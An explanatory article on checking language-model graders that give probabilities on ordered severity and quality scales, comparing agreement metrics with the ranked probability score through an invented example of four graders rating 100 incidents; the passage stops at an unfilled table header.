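# Verifying language model graders that give probabilities on ordered severity and quality scales

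## What does it mean to verify a grader that gives probabilities?

A language model grader, or judge, is a language model that reads an answer, a conversation or a report of an event and assigns it a grade from a written rubric. The rubric lists the possible grades and describes what earns each one. Researchers and companies use these graders where human grading would be too slow or expensive, and the grades are now used in benchmark results, safety assessments and public databases. Verifying a grader means comparing its output with grades from a source there is some reason to trust. Most checks compare one grade with another. Many graders can also give a probability for every grade on the scale, and checking probabilities requires different methods, most of which weather forecasters developed between 1950 and the early 1970s.

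### Rubrics and ordered scales

*RECITE* (2026), a benchmark on revising the eligibility criteria of clinical trials, uses a typical quality rubric. A language model compares a predicted criterion with the correct one and scores it 0 for no correspondence, 1 for poor correspondence with major omissions, 2 for partial correspondence with notable gaps, 3 for good correspondence with minor differences, or 4 if the two are essentially identical.

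Severity rubrics have the same form. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate how bad the harm was in reports from the public AI Incident Database. The scale on the project's harm taxonomy page goes from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The scale adapts a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and adds quantifiable criteria. The model rates each incident separately for ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss.

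Some scales are longer. In Petri, an open-source tool, one model holds test conversations with another and a judge model scores the transcripts. According to the documentation of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, with a written justification. One dimension, "concerning", covers concretely dangerous behaviour. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

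All of these scales are ordinal, meaning that the grades have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. On a severity scale, the step from 1 to 2 may represent a bruise and the step from 4 to 5 many deaths. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tries judge scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points, therefore treats the scores as ordinal data. A check on such a grader must count grading a catastrophe "negligible" as a worse error than grading it 4, without assuming that a 4 is twice as severe as a 2.

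### From one grade to a distribution

A single grade doesn't show how close the model came to giving another one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judge models score each response ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. One rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) treats judge scores as ordinal ratings drawn from a distribution. On a scale of K grades, the predictive distribution for an item is a set of K probabilities, one per grade, that sum to one. It can come from the model's internal scores for the possible grade tokens or from repeated runs.

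Suppose a grader on a five-point severity scale reads two incident reports. It gives the probabilities (0, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, 0) for the first and (0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10) for the second, which is vague about the injuries. Both reduce to a grade of 3, but the probability of a grade of 4 or 5 is 0.05 for the first and 0.35 for the second. This difference matters to people who use cut-offs, as many do. A preset filter in MIT's incident viewer finds "severe or catastrophic" harm by selecting scores of at least 4, and *RECITE* reports the share of predictions that score 3 or more. With a single grade of 3, both reports would fail the MIT filter, even though the second has a 0.35 probability of belonging above its cut-off.

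That argument works only if the 0.35 can be trusted. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), introducing RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, list miscalibration among the known problems of language model judges, along with sensitivity to prompts and a preference for long answers. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, call the model's distribution a noisy measurement, and their results support this. They had language models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews and the sentiment of transcribed video segments. The models gave their most likely grade an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96. For the main model, which has 7 billion parameters, that grade was correct for 66 to 75 percent of the reviews, depending on the product category, and for 32 percent of the video segments.

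### A grade as a forecast

If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain and it rains, we can't tell from that day alone whether the 30 percent was wrong. To check it, we have to collect all the days with a 30 percent forecast and see whether it rained on about three in ten of them.

Jochen Bröcker (2009) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that this is possible in meteorology because forecasters issue forecasts over long periods under more or less stationary conditions, which builds up an archive of forecast-observation pairs. The scores are computed from these pairs alone, so, as he adds, it is irrelevant whether a human or a machine produced the probabilities.

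A language model grader can supply many such pairs. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has classified 1,600 incidents. Subasic and colleagues collected 62,621 judgements from four judge models on five datasets, all with five-point scales. The observation is the reference grade against which the grader is checked, which may come from a person, a panel or a labelling procedure. Unlike tomorrow's weather, the reference grade can already exist when the grader produces its distribution, as long as the grader does so without access to it. On this reading, the grader forecasts the grade that the reference procedure assigns. A probability of 0.25 on "critical" is good if about a quarter of the items that get this distribution have "critical" as their reference grade.

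Weather and climate forecasters also use ordered categories. Tippett, Ranganathan and colleagues (2017) examined monthly forecasts of El Niño and La Niña conditions from 1982 to 2015 in *Assessing probabilistic predictions of ENSO phase and intensity*. The versions with finer categories gave probabilities for weak, moderate and strong events, which is close to a severity scale.

Meteorology also provides a baseline that a useful grader should beat, the base-rate forecast, which meteorologists call climatology. It gives every item the same predictive distribution, the overall shares of the grades. If 10 percent of all incidents are critical, it assigns "critical" a probability of 0.10 for every incident, whether a fatal crash or a misspelt name. Its probabilities always match the observed frequencies, as Bröcker notes, but they are of little use for telling one case from another.

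### Where the likeness fails

For a US rain forecast, "rain" means at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a specific measurement location during the forecast period, as Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Forecasters can check whether it rained by reading a gauge. No instrument measures the severity of an incident or the quality of a summary, so the reference grade is itself a judgement.

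MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and classified them independently, using the same criteria and instructions as eight language models. Their chance-corrected agreement on harm severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random grading would produce. This level is usually labelled "fair". The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus grades, which the study used to judge the models. Each model had to choose a single category, so the study could not test probabilities. If the models had given probabilities, a forecast of 0.25 for the top grade would have been the probability that these two reviewers would agree on that grade after discussion. Another pair might have agreed on different grades, and the same forecasts would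 then have scored better or worse.

The assumption that conditions stay the same is also weaker here than in meteorology. Forecasting centres replace their models too, but they know when they have done so. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score student essays, found that providers change the model behind a judge without notice and that a model can disappear in the middle of a study, problems that human raters do not have. An archive of pairs therefore describes only the model version that produced it.

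Weather forecasts can be checked against every day's weather, but the AI Incident Database depends on people submitting reports, and MIT warns that this introduces some sampling bias. The base rates in such a collection are those of reported incidents, so a grader that matches them may be badly off on cases gathered another way.

The weather tools are still usable. They measure how well a grader's probabilities predict a chosen reference on a chosen collection of items, so a result means little unless we know which reference and items were used.

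### From rain to ranked categories

Allan Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) describes an early example of the problem with simple success rates. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95 percent of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. Tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who never predicts one is also right nearly every time.

Probabilities offered a solution, but forecasters were slow to adopt them. According to Wilks, Cleve Hallenbeck may have given the first description of recognizably modern probability forecasts in 1920. These forecasts attach a number to a clearly defined event. The US Weather Bureau did not make rain probabilities an official nationwide product until 1965.

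By then the Bureau's Glenn Brier had shown how to score them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that verification schemes tempt forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into forecasting something other than what they expect because it scores better. His remedy takes the probability f given to each class j on each occasion i and compares it with E, which is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not:

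P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

The score P is 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for the worst possible ones. Brier calculated it for ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain and got 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. This base-rate forecast is still used as a baseline for comparison. Brier also warned against forecasting "only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them.

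Brier also compared the stated probabilities with what happened in a longer series of 85 forecasts. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts were informative, since it rained after only 7 percent of those below 20 percent, but the probabilities were too extreme. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

Brier's formula works for any number of classes but ignores their order. If an item's reference grade is "none", a grader that puts 0.7 on "none" and 0.3 on "minor" receives the same penalty as one that puts 0.7 on "none" and 0.3 on "critical". In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Epstein addressed this with a scoring system for ranked categories, now called the ranked probability score. Wilks describes how Epstein derived it from decision theory. Epstein started with the choice between paying for protection against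 bad weather and risking a larger loss, which has two possible actions and two possible outcomes, and extended it to K actions and K outcomes.

Murphy, who had been Epstein's doctoral student, split Brier's score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the result as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Roughly, reliability is how far the stated probabilities miss the observed frequencies, resolution is how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is how hard the cases were to begin with. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, trace such splits back to Frederick Sanders in 1963. Bröcker later proved that every strictly proper score can be split in this way. A score is strictly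 proper if a forecaster can expect the best result only by reporting honest probabilities. Epstein's score is strictly proper, so Murphy's idea also applies to graders on ordered scales.

### Four graders and 100 incidents

In an invented example, a panel has graded 100 incidents on a four-level severity scale: none, minor, serious, critical. We take the panel's reference grades as correct. Graders A, B and C all sort the incidents into the same two groups, a low group of 60 that look mild and a high group of 40 that look worse. The sorting is useful but far from perfect, since six incidents in the low group are serious and four in the high group involved no harm.

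| Reference grade | none | minor | serious | critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 36 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| High group | 4 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 40 |
| All incidents | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

A grader gives every incident in a group the same predictive distribution. Real graders produce many more than two distributions, but using two keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Grader D does not sort the incidents and gives the base rates to all 100.

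| Grader | Group | none | minor | serious | critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true frequencies) | Low | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| | High | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| B (overconfident) | Low | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| | High | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C (certain) | Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | High | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D (base rates) | Low | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | High | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

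Grader A's probabilities match the shares in the first table. For example, 36 of the 60 low incidents have the grade "none", and A gives "none" a probability of 0.60. Grader B favors the most common grade in each group but gives it too much probability. For the high group, it puts 0.80 on "serious", although only 14 of the 40 incidents are serious, and 0.10 on "critical", although a quarter are critical. Grader C puts all its probability on one grade, like a judge that returns only a grade, so it gives "critical" a probability of zero for all ten critical incidents. If we keep only the most probable grade, A, B and C are indistinguishable, because each gives "none" to the 60 low incidents and "serious" to the 40 high ones.

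## What do accuracy and agreement metrics leave out?

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 recent papers on language model judges. Papers with graded scores tended to report several rank correlations side by side, while papers with yes-or-no verdicts reported figures such as accuracy and kappa. These metrics miss important faults in a grader even when we set its probabilities aside, and the 100 incidents show how.

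### Five metrics computed by hand

Graders A, B and C each match the panel on 50 of the 100 incidents (36 low and 14 high), miss by one level on 40 and miss by two levels on 10. Exact accuracy is the share of items whose grade equals the reference grade, so each grader scores 0.50. Within-one accuracy also accepts grades that miss by one level, so it is 0.90. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of levels between the two grades, which is (40 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 0.60.

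Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares each distance, so a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. It then compares the average with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

The observed part is (40 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.80. For the chance part, we keep the totals for each grade and pair the two sets of grades at random. A grade of "none" would then have an average squared distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.0 from the panel's grade, and a grade of "serious" also averages 2.0. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.80/2.0 = 0.60. QWK is negative when two sets of grades agree less than they would by chance.

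Spearman correlation uses only the order of the grades. It ranks the items by each set of grades, gives tied items their average rank, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For A, B and C it also comes to 0.60, by coincidence.

| Metric | A, B and C | D | A, one level higher | Always "minor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
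| MAE | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| QWK | 0.60 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.60 | undefined | 0.60 | undefined |

Grader D's most probable grade is "none" for every incident, so its grades give no order to correlate with the panel's. Rao and Callison-Burch advise marking such results as not available instead of dropping them or entering a zero. The last two columns show variations on the example. One raises each of A's grades by a level, so "none" becomes "minor" and "serious" becomes "critical". The other gives "minor" to all 100 incidents.

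### Faults that don't change the score

Exact accuracy gives every miss the same weight. If A, B and C had graded the ten critical incidents "none" instead of "serious", their accuracy would still be 0.50, but their MAE would rise to 0.80. Like Finley's success rate for tornado forecasts, accuracy also hides failures on rare cases, and here the three graders miss all ten critical incidents. In *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025) raise the same objection to the metrics used for models that predict how hard an exam question is. The easiest and hardest levels usually have the fewest questions, so a model can score well while failing on those levels.

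A grader can score especially well on within-one accuracy by avoiding the lowest and highest grades. Answering "minor" every time scores 0.90, the same as A, B and C, because only the ten critical incidents are more than one level away. A grader that copied the panel's grades but changed "none" to "minor" and "critical" to "serious" would score 1.00 without ever reporting a critical incident. Thuy and colleagues add that the choice of tolerance is often arbitrary. One level is a quarter of the range of a five-point scale but a ninth of the range of a ten-point scale.

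MAE accounts for how far off a grade is, but it treats all steps on the scale as equal. Grading a critical incident "serious" raises MAE as much as grading a minor one "none", although the first mistake could matter far more. One error of three levels also counts the same as three errors of one level, and MAE doesn't show whether the grader tends to grade too high or too low.

A constant shift in grades doesn't change Spearman correlation. When every grade is one level too high, the correlation stays at 0.60 while exact accuracy falls to 0.28. The essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters* found real shifts of this kind. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their Pearson correlations with the human scores, which a constant shift doesn't affect either, were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But their average scores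 ranged from 30 points above the human average, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 points below it, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though Claude's correlation was slightly higher than Llama's.

Such a gap matters when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, another strict model. QWK reacts to shifts, as the table shows, but it doesn't measure them. In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a QWK of 0.36, although one scored 56 points below the human average and the other 127 points below.

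### How the mix of grades changes QWK

QWK also depends on the mix of items in the sample, so the same grader can get a different QWK on another collection. Suppose a second collection of incidents has the same two groups, with the same shares of grades inside each, but the low group makes up 90 percent of the incidents instead of 60. A, B and C grade as before. Their accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.575 and their MAE improves from 0.60 to 0.525, but their QWK drops from 0.60 to 0.38. It drops because, with fewer severe incidents, the disagreement expected by chance falls from 2.0 to 1.175, while the observed disagreement falls only from 0.80 to 0.725.

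When nearly all items have the same grade, QWK can be negative even if most ratings match. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, compared ratings of the form of summaries. The ratings matched exactly in 78.6 percent of cases and never differed by more than one point, but QWK was −0.11. The study attributes this to the "kappa paradox", in which chance agreement is close to observed agreement because one grade dominates, and small fluctuations change kappa a lot.

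Researchers disagree about what to report in such cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high raw overlap between safety judges but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero, and concluded that raw agreement greatly overstates consistency. *Exposía* (2026), which deals with the assessment of academic writing, instead reports squared disagreement without correcting for chance, because the corrected figures can mislead when grades are skewed. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports within-one agreement next to QWK for a similar reason, since both its human and its model scores bunched around their averages. But within-one agreement is also easiest to achieve when scores are bunched, as the grader that always answers "minor" shows. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table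 of judge grades against human grades, which lets readers see the bunching and compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

Kappa also depends on how disagreements are weighted. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa for these ratings is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the quadratic figure could have been 0.87, so labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" mean little with only seven items.

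*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* proves that, on a scale with an odd number of grades, QWK does not depend on how many items both raters give the middle grade if one rater uses the grades symmetrically. On a five-point scale, symmetric use means giving 1 as often as 5 and 2 as often as 4.

### The incentive to hide doubt

All five metrics also leave out the probabilities that distinguish A, B and C. A metric that takes one grade per item affects which grade a grader should report.

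*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price to illustrate the problem. A "statistician" who knows the process behind the price forecasts its true expected value each day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error (MAE), 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the price is usually low but occasionally jumps, which pulls the expected value well above the typical value. If the statistician forecasts the median instead, the MAE drops to 0.86.

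A forecaster minimizes its expected MAE by reporting the median of its distribution, minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the mean, and maximizes its expected exact accuracy by reporting the most likely grade. Grader D's most likely grade is "none", with a probability of 0.40, but its median is "minor", where the cumulative probability first passes one half. D's MAE in the table is 1.00 because it reports its most likely grade. If it reported the median, its MAE would be 0.80 and its accuracy would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, although its probabilities for every incident would be the same.

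Within-one accuracy rewards graders for avoiding the ends of the scale. Gneiting shows that when a forecast counts as correct within a fixed tolerance, the best report is the midpoint of the interval that holds the most probability. For A's low group, that report is "minor", which is within one level of every incident's grade, even though 60 percent of the incidents are graded "none". If A answered "minor" for the whole group, within-one accuracy over all 100 incidents would rise from 0.90 to 0.96, but exact accuracy would fall from 0.50 to 0.32.

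A single grade cannot show that A is less sure than C. If A tried to show this by varying its answers, for example by grading a high incident "serious" 35 percent of the time and "critical" 25 percent of the time, its expected accuracy would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. A team that selects graders by accuracy or MAE has no reason to prefer honest probabilities, because made-up ones don't worsen either metric.

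*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) notes that the metrics recommended for medical image grading, QWK and expected cost, also assess only the final grade. A doctor might order another test at a 45 percent probability of disease, even though "healthy" is the more likely answer, but neither metric measures whether that probability is accurate.

### When agreement metrics are enough

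Many uses of a grader don't involve probabilities. A team choosing between two versions of a chatbot might use only the grades, keeping the version with more answers graded 4 or 5. A team that sends the fifty worst transcripts to a reviewer only needs to know how the transcripts rank. Agreement metrics fit these uses, and they also work with graders that return a grade without probabilities.

Human raters are graders of that kind, so agreement metrics are the natural way to compare a model with people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts grade the same items, calculated kappa for all ten pairs of experts, and compared the judge's QWK with that range. Such a comparison can change how a low figure looks. *LLM Judges as Raters* used four sets of English essays, each with two trained human raters. The best model on each set had a correlation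 of 0.51 to 0.69 with one of the raters, and the other rater's correlation with that same person was only 0.62 to 0.77.

Comparing two agreement metrics can also narrow down why judges disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judge models score 200 outputs on each of its model-graded metrics. The judges' agreement on rankings was nearly identical to their agreement on scores, so they differed about which outputs were better. If one judge had merely been stricter than the others, their rankings would have agreed much better than their scores.

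A large offset does not always distort a comparison between judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* corrected each model for its average strictness and then ranked the models again by QWK. The largest reversal between two models was 0.029, well within what chance could produce. The test was weak because it could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, but it gives no reason to think that strictness had distorted the choice of judge. The offset clearly did matter for decisions based on the score itself, such as passing or failing an essay.

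### Models that separate the rater from the item

Educational testing has a more thorough way to analyze grades. If a strict examiner gives an essay a 3 and a lenient one gives it a 4, we would like to estimate the quality of the essay and the strictness of the examiners separately. Latent-trait models do this by assuming that each item has an unobserved quality, θ, and that each rater turns θ into a grade with some randomness. (Psychometricians usually say "severity" for a rater's strictness, which is confusing when the grades themselves measure the severity of an incident.)

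Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model. It gives the probability that an item receives grade k or higher:

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Each bₖ is the quality at which an item has an even chance of getting at least grade k. A strict judge has high values of bₖ, and a judge that rarely gives the top grade has a high value for that grade. The parameter a describes how sharply the judge distinguishes items on either side of a threshold.

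Choi and colleagues fitted the model to scores from seven language models, each given four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. No language model met their standards of consistency on every grading criterion. They also found that a judge that only gives 3, 4 or 5 provides no data for locating the lower thresholds, so its parameters are not comparable with those of a judge that uses the whole scale.

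The many-facet Rasch model gives strictness a term of its own. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it, the odds of choosing response k over the one just below it follow from

log [P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ describes the item, δ the question or criterion, α the rater's strictness, and τₖ the step between the two responses. If one rater's α is 0.7 higher than another's, the stricter rater's odds of choosing the higher response are about half the other rater's.

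Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to nine language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. They fixed the scale using human ratings, which let them compare the models with people directly. All nine were less strict than the median human, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. But a single strictness number per model was not enough, because strictness varied by question. Relative to their own averages, the models were generally stricter on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, and more lenient on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech.

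The same study found a fault that agreement metrics didn't detect. The nine models agreed well with each other on the violence question (chance-corrected agreement of 0.758), but they weren't really using a five-point scale. The estimated steps between the five responses were out of order, which means at least one response was never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness.

Estimates of quality and strictness still leave out how hard a particular item is to grade. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the grades that eight human raters and 17 language models gave 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They measured how hard each summary was to grade on each criterion by how far the actual grades strayed from the Rasch model's predictions. The expert raters and the larger language models largely agreed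 on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.688) but hardly at all on which were hard to grade (0.092). A judge's agreement with people on quality is therefore weak evidence that it will be unsure where people are unsure.

These models also rest on assumptions that the grades alone can't confirm. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) use a Rasch model to stop lenient judges from inflating the scores of the systems they grade. They point out that a single θ is only an approximation when quality has several dimensions, and that correcting for known biases doesn't prove that θ measures the intended quality. Unless human ratings fix the scale, as they do in Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison, a model fitted to language model judges can only show which judges are stricter than the others.

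The graded response model and the Rasch model both produce a probability for every grade. They estimate how often a rater would give each grade to an item of a certain quality, based on the grades that raters have already given. These probabilities are different from those the grader itself assigns to the panel's grade. Either model would give graders A, B and C the same parameters if it were fitted to their grades.

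## How does the ranked probability score work?

Graders A, B and C give the 100 incidents the same grades, so only a score that uses their probabilities can tell them apart. Brier's score uses the probabilities but ignores the order of the grades. Epstein's ranked probability score (RPS) accounts for the order by using cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of "serious or lower" instead of the probability of "serious" alone.

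### One penalty per threshold

A threshold is a cut between two adjacent grades, so a scale of K grades has K − 1 thresholds. Let Fₖ be the total probability that the grader gives to grade k and all lower grades. Let Oₖ be 1 if the reference grade is k or lower, and 0 if it is higher. The RPS of one item is

RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

Suppose the panel graded an incident in the high group as "serious". Grader A gave it the probabilities (0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.25), so the running totals at the three thresholds are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.75.

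| Threshold | A's probability of a grade below the cut | Observed | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none / minor | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| minor / serious | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| serious / critical | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The RPS is the sum of the last column, 0.2325. If the panel had graded the incident "critical", the last gap would have been 0.75 instead of 0.25, and the RPS would have risen to 0.7325. If the panel had graded it "none", the RPS would have been 1.2325.

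Lower scores are better. The best score is 0, and the worst is K − 1, which a grader gets when it is certain of one end of the scale and the reference grade is at the other. Some papers, including Galdran (2023) and *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), divide the sum by K − 1 so that the worst score is always 1. Thuy and colleagues leave the sum as it is. On a four-grade scale, dividing turns 0.2325 into 0.0775, so readers need to know which version each paper uses before comparing their scores.

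Each squared gap is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast, such as "this incident is less than critical". (Brier's original formula sums the squared errors for both the yes and the no, which doubles the score.) *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes RPS as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. With only two grades, there is one threshold, so RPS equals the Brier score.

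If a grader is certain, every Fₖ is 0 or 1. The squared gap is then 1 at each threshold between the grader's grade and the reference grade, and 0 at the others. So the RPS is the number of levels by which the two grades differ, and its average over many items is the mean absolute error (MAE). Thuy and colleagues point out that this means people can directly compare graders that return a single grade with graders that return probabilities.

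They also write that RPS does not assume equal distances between grades, which is only partly true. RPS never treats the grades as numbers, but it gives every threshold the same weight, so for certain forecasts it has the same weakness as MAE. Giving more weight to the squared gap at an important threshold fixes this.

### Why honest probabilities score best

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than their beliefs. It is strictly proper if any other report makes their expected score worse. For RPS, the proof starts with a single threshold.

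Suppose a grader believes that an item falls below the threshold with probability q, but reports f. With probability q, the item does fall below it and the penalty is (1 − f)². Otherwise the penalty is f². The expected penalty is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The grader's report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero if f = q and positive for any other report, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty at this threshold. The expected RPS is the sum of these penalties over all thresholds, and honest probabilities minimize it because they minimize each penalty.

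The grader's actual beliefs are also the only report that minimizes the expected score, because a report must match them at all K − 1 thresholds to reach the minimum. The cumulative probabilities then fix the probability of each grade by subtraction. For example, if "minor or lower" has a probability of 0.40 and "none" has 0.10, "minor" must have 0.30. RPS is therefore strictly proper. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* (2020) proves propriety in the same way but denies that it is strict, arguing that individual probabilities can be switched without changing the sum. This is a mistake, because switching two unequal probabilities changes at least one cumulative probability and raises the expected score.

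Grader A's high group shows the size of the incentive. Reporting the true frequencies gives an average RPS of 0.5175, while claiming certainty that every incident in the group is "serious" gives 0.75. Exact accuracy is 14 out of 40 either way.

### Scoring the four graders

The table shows the average penalty at each threshold over all 100 incidents. The three penalties add up to the RPS.

| Grader | none / minor | minor / serious | serious / critical | RPS | Skill |
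|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true frequencies) | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.405 | 0.25 |
| B (overconfident) | 0.238 | 0.192 | 0.084 | 0.514 | 0.05 |
| C (certain) | 0.280 | 0.220 | 0.100 | 0.600 | −0.11 |
| D (base rates) | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.540 | 0 |

A, B and C have the same accuracy, MAE, QWK and Spearman correlation, but their RPS ranges from 0.405 to 0.600. C's RPS equals its MAE because C is always certain. C also does worse than D at every threshold, even though D gives every incident the same probabilities. Someone who needs probabilities would do better to use the base rates than to treat C's grades as certain.

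The last column is the skill score. Gneiting and Raftery define it as the grader's improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. A perfect RPS is 0, so with the base-rate forecast as the reference the formula becomes

skill = 1 − RPS of the grader / RPS of the base-rate forecast

A perfect grader has a skill of 1, and a grader with negative skill is worse than the base rates. Climate researchers use the same formula. *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to measure forecasts of El Niño and La Niña against climatology. Dividing RPS by K − 1 doesn't change the skill score, since the divisor cancels.

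A skill score helps when comparing collections that are not equally hard. In the collection from the previous section where the low group makes up 90 percent of the incidents, A's RPS improves from 0.405 to 0.349, although A behaves exactly as before. The base-rate forecast improves even more, from 0.540 to 0.399, because most incidents are now mild. A's skill therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.13. B's falls from 0.05 to −0.13, so B goes from slightly better than the base-rate forecast to worse than it.

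Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and Gneiting and Raftery suggest that similar arguments may hold for other scores. With hundreds of labelled items this is a minor concern, but it is still safer to train or select graders on the RPS itself and use the skill score to describe the result.

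### How it differs from the Brier and log scores

The third common choice is the log score, also called log loss, cross-entropy or ignorance. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to the reference grade. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) calls it local, because the probabilities of the other grades do not affect it. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper.

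Galdran uses a three-grade example, where the first grade is the true one, to show that the Brier and log scores don't account for the distance between grades. The two forecasts are (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/4, 0, 3/4). Both give the true grade a probability of 1/4, but the first puts the rest on the neighbouring grade and the second puts it on the farthest grade. Both forecasts have a Brier score of 1.125 and a log score of 2 bits. The RPS is 0.5625 for the first and 1.125 for the second, or 0.28 and 0.56 after dividing by K − 1. The first forecast gets half the penalty because it is wrong at one threshold instead of two.

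Galdran also ran experiments on large collections of graded medical images and concluded that RPS suits probabilistic ordinal predictions better than the alternatives. Researchers have since applied it to language models. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) scores the probabilities that models give to four ordered confidence labels, from "low" to "very high". It uses RPS because the Brier and log scores treat all mistakes as equally wrong. The paper treats a lower RPS as better calibration, but this is only partly right. A and D both match the observed frequencies perfectly, yet A's RPS is much lower because A separates mild incidents from severe ones. To measure calibration apart from this separation, RPS must be divided into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

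The choice of score affects the verdict on the example.

| Grader | RPS | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
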